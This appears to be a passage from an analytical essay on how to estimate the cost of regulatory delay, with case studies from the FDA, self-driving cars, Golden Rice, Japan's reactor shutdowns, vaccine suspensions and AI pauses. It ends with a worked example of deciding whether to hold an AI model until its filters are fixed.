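Supporters of a duty to count the cost of delay think that regulators are already far too cautious. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, journalists can find the victims and Congress can hold hearings, but people who die while a good drug is delayed usually don't know that it could have saved them. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count.

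The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's deadlines, gives a fuller account in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's influence over companies, doctors and Congress depends on its reputation for protecting the public. When the agency withdraws a drug, it openly admits an error, but a late approval can look like thoroughness. On this account, a cautious official protects the agency's authority as well as her own career.

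Psychologists have found a similar tendency in people with no career at stake. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked participants to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could cause deaths. Many rejected the vaccine even when it would kill considerably fewer children than the disease. This preference for harm through inaction is called omission bias. Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that the method exaggerated the effect, and found little of it in their own vaccination experiments. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated another classic experiment and found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. The bias seems to be real, but its size depends a lot on the question.

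Omission bias and fear of blame both favour delay in approving a new drug, because doing nothing keeps it off the market. But when a chemical is already in use, doing nothing leaves people exposed, so an official who feared blame for acting would have left asbestos in use. The blame argument therefore supports a duty to count the cost of delay in licensing decisions, but not a general duty to count the cost of every restriction.

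Some of the people who wait are already visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to drugs. Carpenter found in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) that the agency approved drugs sooner when newspapers and television covered the disease more and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. In the terms used above, j was already fairly high for patients with a powerful lobby and low for the rest. A duty to count everyone who is waiting would mainly help patients with obscure diseases and no lobby. For patients with a powerful lobby, it might add a number to pressure that was already strong enough.

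### Executives face the opposite pressure

An AI company's chief executive will notice the cost of delay even without a legal duty to count it, because customers leave, rivals catch up and the share price may fall within days. Shareholders do not see the harm that a delay prevents, just as Congress does not see the patients who died waiting for a drug to be approved.

Companies have reasons to be careful, as when Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion could remove a one-in-1,000 risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by delaying a model, at a cost of $5 billion in profit to the firm and $10 billion in benefits to its customers. The delay would cost society $15 billion and prevent an expected loss of $100 billion, so the firm should wait. But its shareholders would give up $5 billion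 to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, so they would prefer to release the model.

A duty to count the customers' $10 billion makes this worse, because it gives the executive a public-spirited reason for the decision shareholders already wanted. It doesn't require the executive to count the $99 billion of expected harm to other people. A duty to count that harm would be far more useful.

### What decides the direction of the bias

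Who makes the decision probably matters most. A duty to count the cost of delay is likely to correct a bias when an official would otherwise ignore that cost, as when an FDA reviewer asks for another two-year trial. The same duty is likely to create or worsen a bias when a company that already feels the cost, such as an AI developer, writes the analysis itself.

If an analysis puts a number on the cost of delay, it should also put a number, or at least a range, on the harm. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports advice from Chang and colleagues that, where this is impossible, whoever presents the choice should stress how large the unquantified side is. A rule can also keep the worst harms from being weighed against costs at all, as the NRC's adequate-protection standard does.

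When the probability of harm is unknown, a net-benefit test favours release if the regulator has the burden of proof and restraint if the developer has it. Independent checks reduce errors in either side's figures, but they can't establish the unknown probability.

### A study that could measure it

Comparing approvals before and after a government introduces such a duty would not settle the question. A researcher could test, for example, whether British regulators became more permissive once the growth duty applied to them, but could not easily tell whether the additional approvals were mistakes. Disasters are too rare for a count of them to show this.

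An experiment with invented products would avoid this problem. Researchers would write several hundred case files, each with a true cost of delay and a true probability and size of harm that they had set themselves. The files would contain only the incomplete evidence that a real reviewer might see. Former regulators and safety staff from AI companies would then decide whether to release each product or wait. The researchers would randomly assign them to groups:

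- no mention of the cost of delay
- a figure for the cost of delay, with the harm in words
- figures with ranges for both
- the same figures, but with the cost of delay doubled, as a company might present it

Because the researchers know the true values, they can compare every decision with the one that full information would support. They can also estimate the ratio of j to k from the point at which reviewers are equally likely to release or wait. If reviewers reach that point when the cost of delay is four times the harm it prevents, the ratio is a quarter. Detecting a rise in wrongful approvals from 20% to 30% would take about 290 independent decisions in each group, and more in practice because each reviewer would judge several cases.

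An experiment with volunteers would miss much of the pressure on real decision-makers, who can face hearings or falling share prices. The researchers could recreate a little of that pressure by warning some reviewers that they will be publicly named for each harmful approval, and promising others a bonus for every product released on time. If the duty reduced errors in the first group and increased them in the second, that would be good evidence that the duty's effect depends on who applies it.

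## How to estimate the cost of delay honestly

A duty to count the cost of delay improves decisions only if the estimates are reasonably accurate. Accurate estimates are hard to make, even for researchers with no commercial interest in the result. Two studies of Japan's decision to shut down its nuclear reactors, for example, estimated yearly death tolls that differ by a factor of about seven. Most large errors come from a few identifiable mistakes about the terms of the formula.

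### Self-driving cars and the benefit per month

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how many people would die if regulators kept self-driving cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy the cars from 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all driving by 2060. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, the cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are almost perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

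That figure comes from the unfavourable end of the range. The researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tried 500 scenarios. Early introduction never did worse in the long run, but in some scenarios the two policies saved about the same number of lives.

Self-driving cars would save few lives at first, so the average of about 2,200 lives a month (520,000 divided by the 240 months of delay) is too high a value for b at the start. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars did 1% of the driving and were 10% safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 37 lives a year, or about three a month. If they did 80% of the driving and were 90% safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 26,640 a year, or 2,220 a month.

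The right figure depends on how a delay affects later adoption. If a one-month delay moves the whole adoption curve back by a month, society eventually loses a month of the mature benefit, or 2,220 lives, most of them decades later. If buyers soon catch up, the loss is far smaller. RAND's second scenario lies between these cases, because a 20-year launch delay postpones the 80% mark by only ten years, from 2060 to 2070.

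RAND's argument also relies on the cars improving faster the more miles they drive, so that early mass adoption makes them safer sooner. Events since 2017 weaken this part of the argument. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, mainly because the technology wasn't ready, and the first driverless services ran small fleets in a few cities. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported that its cars had about 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same 127 million miles, driven up to September 2025. That distance is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. A small fleet seems to have reached roughly the level of safety projected for 2035 in RAND's first scenario, after 15 years of sales to the public.

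These figures come from the company, which also chose where its cars would drive, and they provide very little evidence about deaths. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had one or two fatal crashes over the same distance. RAND estimated lives lost, so checking its estimate properly would take several times as many miles. Still, the injury data suggest that keeping today's best robotaxis off the road would sacrifice more safety per mile than RAND assumed for the first models, while a slow start in a few cities sacrifices less than RAND feared.

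Kalra herself did not recommend releasing the cars as soon as they were slightly better drivers than people. She warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right moment was probably between the two scenarios. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Waymo kept expanding, so the backlash did not stop the whole industry.

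### Golden Rice and who caused the delay

The term m covers only the months that a decision adds. The time between an invention and its first use is often much longer, and critics of a regulator may attribute all of it to the rules.

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The scientists described the first version in 2000, but India never approved the rice. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India over a decade. They used an option-value model to calculate that, if the delay was rational, the government must have believed the rice would impose costs of at least $199 million a year. They took this as a sign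 of the opponents' power.

The estimate treats Golden Rice as available from the early 2000s, but approval in 2002 would not have given Indian farmers a rice worth planting. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it with local varieties. When Indian researchers crossed one of the leading lines with Swarna, a popular Indian rice, the plants were stunted and yielded poorly because the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene involved in growth.

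If technical problems explain seven of the ten years, regulation accounts for three, and its share of the loss falls from 1.4 million life-years to 420,000. But the two causes overlap, because breeders discover bad lines by growing them in fields, and strict rules on field trials slow that down. Developers who need separate approval for each inserted line also have a reason to pick one early and stay with it, even if a better one turns up. A fair estimate would therefore give a range. The low end would count only the time after breeders had good seed as regulatory delay, and the high end would add part of the breeding time.

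Opponents of the rice can make the reverse mistake by attributing the whole delay to bad plants. An analyst can test either claim by writing a year-by-year history of what would have happened without the rule, including the failures.

### Japan's reactors and what people used instead

Nuclear reactors supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident at Fukushima in March 2011. The government then closed the country's other reactors, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies replaced much of the lost output by burning imported fossil fuels, so the Japanese paid more for electricity and used somewhat less of it, but did not lose the full 30%.

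*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2020) estimates how many people died because of higher electricity prices. Prices rose by about 10% in regions that had used almost no nuclear power and by up to 40% in those that had relied on it. People responded by using less electricity, especially in winter, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had 28% of the population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the total was about 4,600.

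Neidell and colleagues compared this with the accident's toll, which they put at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They concluded that giving up nuclear power had probably done more harm than good. The abstract of the 2021 journal version does not include this conclusion.

The conclusion may be correct, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because closing other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The deaths the closures caused should be compared with the deaths they prevented by making another accident less likely. If each accident killed as many people as Fukushima, the closures would have had to prevent more than three accidents in four years to prevent as many deaths as they caused, which is hardly plausible.

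A much worse accident could change the result. About 160,000 people left the area around Fukushima, and the evacuation killed a little under 1% of them. If an accident forced 30 million people out of greater Tokyo and the same share died, the toll would be about 230,000. The closures would then have prevented as many deaths as they caused if they removed a 2% chance of such a disaster. That seems a high probability for a four-year period, so the closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented. But that conclusion depends on an estimate of this probability, which can't be derived from the price of electricity.

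Government campaigns, as well as prices, led households to use less electricity. The government asked them to save power, with a target of 15% for the Tokyo region in the summer of 2011, and told people to set their air conditioners no lower than 28°C or to use fans. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. It estimates about 7,710 premature deaths a year, compared with about 1,100 a year when the figure from Neidell and colleagues is scaled up to the whole country.

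He and Tanaka calculated that higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use. Government appeals, information campaigns and social pressure seem to have mattered more. This may explain why the earlier study found additional deaths in winter but not in summer. An analyst who assumes that people react only to prices will miss much of the change in their behavior.

It is less clear that all 7,710 deaths should be attributed to the shutdown. The government could have exempted old people from the campaign or asked factories to save more. The earthquake and tsunami would also have kept some reactors offline whatever the government decided. However, the 1,280 deaths in the earlier study exclude those caused by pollution from the replacement fuels. Estimating s therefore requires describing the substitute in some detail, including its price, its side effects and what officials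 will ask people to do without.

### Vaccine suspensions and public trust

In mid-March 2021 Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. The European Medicines Agency soon announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and these countries resumed vaccination within about ten days. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2* (Faranda et al., 2021) modelled such interruptions in France and Italy. It found that the additional Covid deaths would far outnumber deaths from clots, even on pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine.

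The size of the loss depends largely on what people do once vaccination resumes. Suppose a country gives a vaccine to 50,000 people a day and stops for four days, so 200,000 people get their injection a week late. If an unvaccinated person has a one-in-20,000 chance of dying of Covid each week, the delay causes ten deaths. Now suppose the suspension also frightens people, and 15% of the four million who were due to get the vaccine refuse it and wait ten weeks for a different one. This adds 600,000 × 10 / 20,000 = 300 deaths, thirty times as many as the delayed injections caused.

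In a YouGov poll published soon after the suspensions, 55% of Germans considered the vaccine unsafe, up from 40% in February. In Britain, which had not suspended it, about three-quarters still thought it safe. But the suspensions may not have been the only cause, since the clots were in the news everywhere and Britons may have trusted the vaccine more because it was developed at Oxford. If two-thirds of the people who refused the vaccine would have refused it because of the news alone, the suspension is responsible for 100 of the 300 deaths in the example.

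A suspension can also preserve trust. Some people accept a vaccine because they expect officials to stop using it if something goes wrong. They might have been angrier if doctors had carried on, because the clots turned out to be real, though rare. By the end of March, Germany had restricted the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 or over, who faced a higher risk from Covid and a lower risk of clots. If the suspensions made such restrictions come sooner, an analyst should credit them with any lives saved as a result.

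The formula has no term for trust, so the analyst has to add this loss or gain separately. The estimate is uncertain, so the best approach is to publish the result with and without it.

### Why six weeks can become three days

The length of a pause is a poor guide to the length of the delay it causes. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median forecast is that Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

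The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continued. Researchers can still find better algorithms during the six weeks, and the company can use them when pretraining begins, so the later model should be better than one started in November. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the stock of unused discoveries an overhang. They analysed a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit how well models may predict text during pretraining. If developers kept improving their algorithms under such a limit, a company could catch up very quickly once it broke the limit or the limit was relaxed. Someone could also steal the discoveries in the meantime.

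Companies can instead wait before using a new model in their own research. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers this to delaying training, partly because it avoids an overhang of algorithms. Larsen and colleagues point out that it creates a different overhang, of finished models waiting to be used. The table shows the results when forecasters add various pauses to the AI Futures Project's model.

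| Pause | Milestone | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
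| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a single six-week delay because companies repeat it with every model, and each late model makes the next one later. The effect is still modest because researchers can spend the wait using the best model that has already passed, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

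These figures don't measure how long customers wait. A hospital that wants Anthropic's next model may get it up to six weeks late, even if the company's long-run progress slips by only three days. So the cost of the delay and its effect on dangerous capabilities need separate values of m.

Assuming that a delay in AI delays its benefits equally can greatly inflate the estimated deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If those cures would prevent 30 million deaths a year, and Anthropic's six-week delay made them arrive six weeks later, it would cause about 3.5 million deaths. If the cures arrived only three days later, it would cause about 250,000. If clinical trials determine when patients get the cures, and the AI is ready long before the trials finish, the delay might cause almost no deaths.

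A small m also reduces the benefit of the delay. Postponing dangerous capabilities by three days gives society very little time to prepare, so the case for Anthropic's delay depends on the improvements in security and alignment it hoped to make in the six weeks. The projections by Lifland and his colleagues have wide margins of error. They also want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so they have a reason to emphasise how little a short delay does.

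### A procedure

An analyst can avoid most of these mistakes by working through eight steps:

1. Name the alternative. Say what the company or regulator would do without the delay, and what people will use in the meantime.
2. Separate postponed benefits from those that people lose for good.
3. Count what the delay buys, such as repairs, test results or time to prepare.
4. Give a range for every uncertain number.
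5. Apply the same standard of evidence and the same time horizon to harms and benefits.
6. Calculate the probability of disaster at which the decision would change.
7. Have someone with no stake in the decision produce the figures.
8. Publish them, and compare them later with what happened.

The order matters a little, because an analyst who values the benefits before naming the alternative will usually value the whole product, as if everyone would otherwise go without. The probability of a disaster is the one number nobody can supply, so in the sixth step the analyst asks only whether it is above or below a stated figure, which experts can at least argue about.

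### A three-month hold, worked through

Suppose an AI company has finished a new general assistant, and 20 million people are likely to use it. Testers find that a determined person can bypass its filters and get help with a biological weapon. Engineers expect to fix the filters in three months. The numbers that follow are invented.

The company could hold the model until the filters are repaired, or release it now and repair them while people use it. Because the company keeps the model's weights on its own computers, it can add better filters after release, so holding the model mainly affects the risk from use during those three months.

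The model would save each user time worth $45 a month, or $900 million a month across all users. Better medical answers would also save ten lives a month, worth $100 million at $10 million per life. The benefit b is therefore $1 billion a month, and a careless analyst would put the cost of a three-month hold at $3 billion.

Most of this benefit has a substitute, however. The company's older model and its rivals already provide 80% of it. A quarter of the rest comes from tasks that users can postpone without loss, such as translating an archive, which leaves 15% as the value of s. The company also lacks the computing power to serve anyone during the first month, so the hold removes only two months of use. Finally, the model has a 90% chance of doing more good than harm, leaving aside the risk of a catastrophe. The expected cost of the delay is

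C = 0.9 × $1 billion × 2 × 0.15 = $270 million

which is less than a tenth of the careless estimate.

Next comes what the hold buys. It prevents some everyday harm, such as fraud, worth perhaps $20 million. It may also prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the danger is a pandemic that would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at the value per life used for the benefits. Let P be the probability that someone would cause it with help from the model during the three months. Let f be the probability that the hold would stop such a person, who might otherwise succeed with a rival's model. The hold is worthwhile if

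P × f × $10 trillion + $20 million > $270 million

If f is one half, the break-even probability is

P = $250 million / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. The company should hold the model if the risk is higher than this and release it if the risk is lower. With the careless estimate of $3 billion, the break-even probability would have been about one in 1,700, and a company that put the risk at one in 5,000 would have released the model by mistake.

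All of the inputs are uncertain. At the low end, the model might be worth $600 million a month, with 1.5 months of use lost and 10% of the benefit irreplaceable, for a cost of $81 million. At the high end, the figures might be $1.5 billion, three months and 25%, for a cost of about $1 billion. The table shows the break-even probability for each cost at three values of f.

| Cost of the delay | Hold stops 10% of such attackers | Hold stops 50% | Hold stops 90% |
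|---|---|---|---|
| $81 million | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 148,000 |
| $270 million | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,000 |

The corners of the table exaggerate the uncertainty a little, because the estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction. The range is still useful. If experts agree that the risk is about one in 500, the company should hold the model under every assumption in the table, and if they agree on one in a million, it should release the model. For risks in between, f may be the most valuable thing to investigate. For instance, the company could test whether rivals' models would give an attacker the same help, which takes only an ordinary experiment, unlike estimating the probability of a pandemic.

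The size of the catastrophe matters as much as f. A pandemic ten times as deadly would divide every figure in the table by ten, so one in 20,000 would become one in 200,000. If the danger were human extinction, the company would need a limit on the risk instead.

### Adding a third option

The calculation so far compares only two choices. The company could also release the model immediately to customers whose identity and work it has checked, such as hospitals and established businesses, and make everyone else wait three months. Suppose these customers would receive 60% of the benefit and account for 60% of the everyday harm but only 5% of the risk of catastrophe.

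Compared with releasing the model to everyone, this option loses 40% of the $270 million, or $108 million. It prevents $8 million of everyday harm and 95% of the catastrophic risk that a full hold would remove. With f at one half, it is better than a general release if P is above

$100 million / (0.95 × 0.5 × $10 trillion)

or about one in 47,500. A full hold would remove the remaining 5% of the risk but lose another $162 million of benefits, while preventing $12 million more of everyday harm. It is better than the restricted release only if P is above

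$150 million / (0.05 × 0.5 × $10 trillion)

or about one in 1,700.

The restricted release is therefore the best choice for any risk between one in 47,500 and one in 1,700. That range includes the old break-even point of one in 20,000, where releasing the model and holding it had seemed equally good. An analysis can get every number right and still recommend the wrong action if it leaves out the best alternative. The result depends on how well the company checks its customers, because if an attacker could easily pose as a hospital, the restricted release would carry much more than 5% of the risk of a full release.

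### One standard for both sides

The example's estimate of ten lives a month needs evidence too. If the company has only a few doctors' impressions that the model gives better answers, it should not reject a biologist's estimate of P for lack of data. It could accept both as rough judgements with wide ranges, or leave both out and look at what remains.

Someone who counts the cures that Amodei expects from AI should also count the dangers he expects, which he discusses in the same essay. Both forecasts are guesses by the same well-informed person, who runs an AI company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post recalls that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 15% to 25%.

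It is just as important to count benefits and harms over the same period. Someone might use a dangerous technique three years after learning it from the model in the second month, and a scientist who got an idea from the model that same month might take ten years to turn it into a drug. An analyst who follows the drug for ten years but stops counting attacks when the hold ends will favour release, while doing the opposite will favour delay. RAND was right to follow its cars until 2070, because over a shorter period the first few crashes could have outweighed the benefits of a technology that hardly anyone was using yet.

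### Who should do the sums, and how to check them

The company in the example knows the most about its model and has the most to gain from a high estimate of C. A campaign group that wants AI development to stop would gain from a low one. Lifland expects disputes over which models a government should block, but he would still rather give the government that power than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. A workable arrangement is for the company to supply the data and for outside economists and safety researchers to make the estimates, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

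Complete independence is hard to find in a small field. When Kalra worked on the RAND study, her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving car start-up. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his companies had influenced the report. Disclosure helps readers decide how closely to check the assumptions. RAND also made the assumptions easier to check by letting readers change four of the variables and see the effect on lives saved. A regulator could require both of any estimate a company submits.

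The company should also check its estimates six months after the hold, when it would know how many people used the model, how much they preferred it to the older one, how long the repair took and whether testers could still get past the filters. If it had expected 20 million users and got eight million, its estimate of b was probably too high. If rivals' customers barely noticed the new model, its estimate of s was probably too high as well.

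Nobody can check P in this way, because three months without a pandemic would be almost certain even at a risk of one in 1,000. But the company can count how many users tried to get dangerous help, how many succeeded before the repair, and how many of those it had to report to the police. These counts can show whether the people who estimated the probability of a catastrophe had a realistic picture of the attackers, but they won't give the probability itself.

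A regulator can learn little from a single comparison, since an unbiased estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. It could learn much more from the records of 20 or 30 holds. If companies' estimates of the cost of delay had averaged three times what outside reviewers later calculated, the regulator could divide the next estimate by three.
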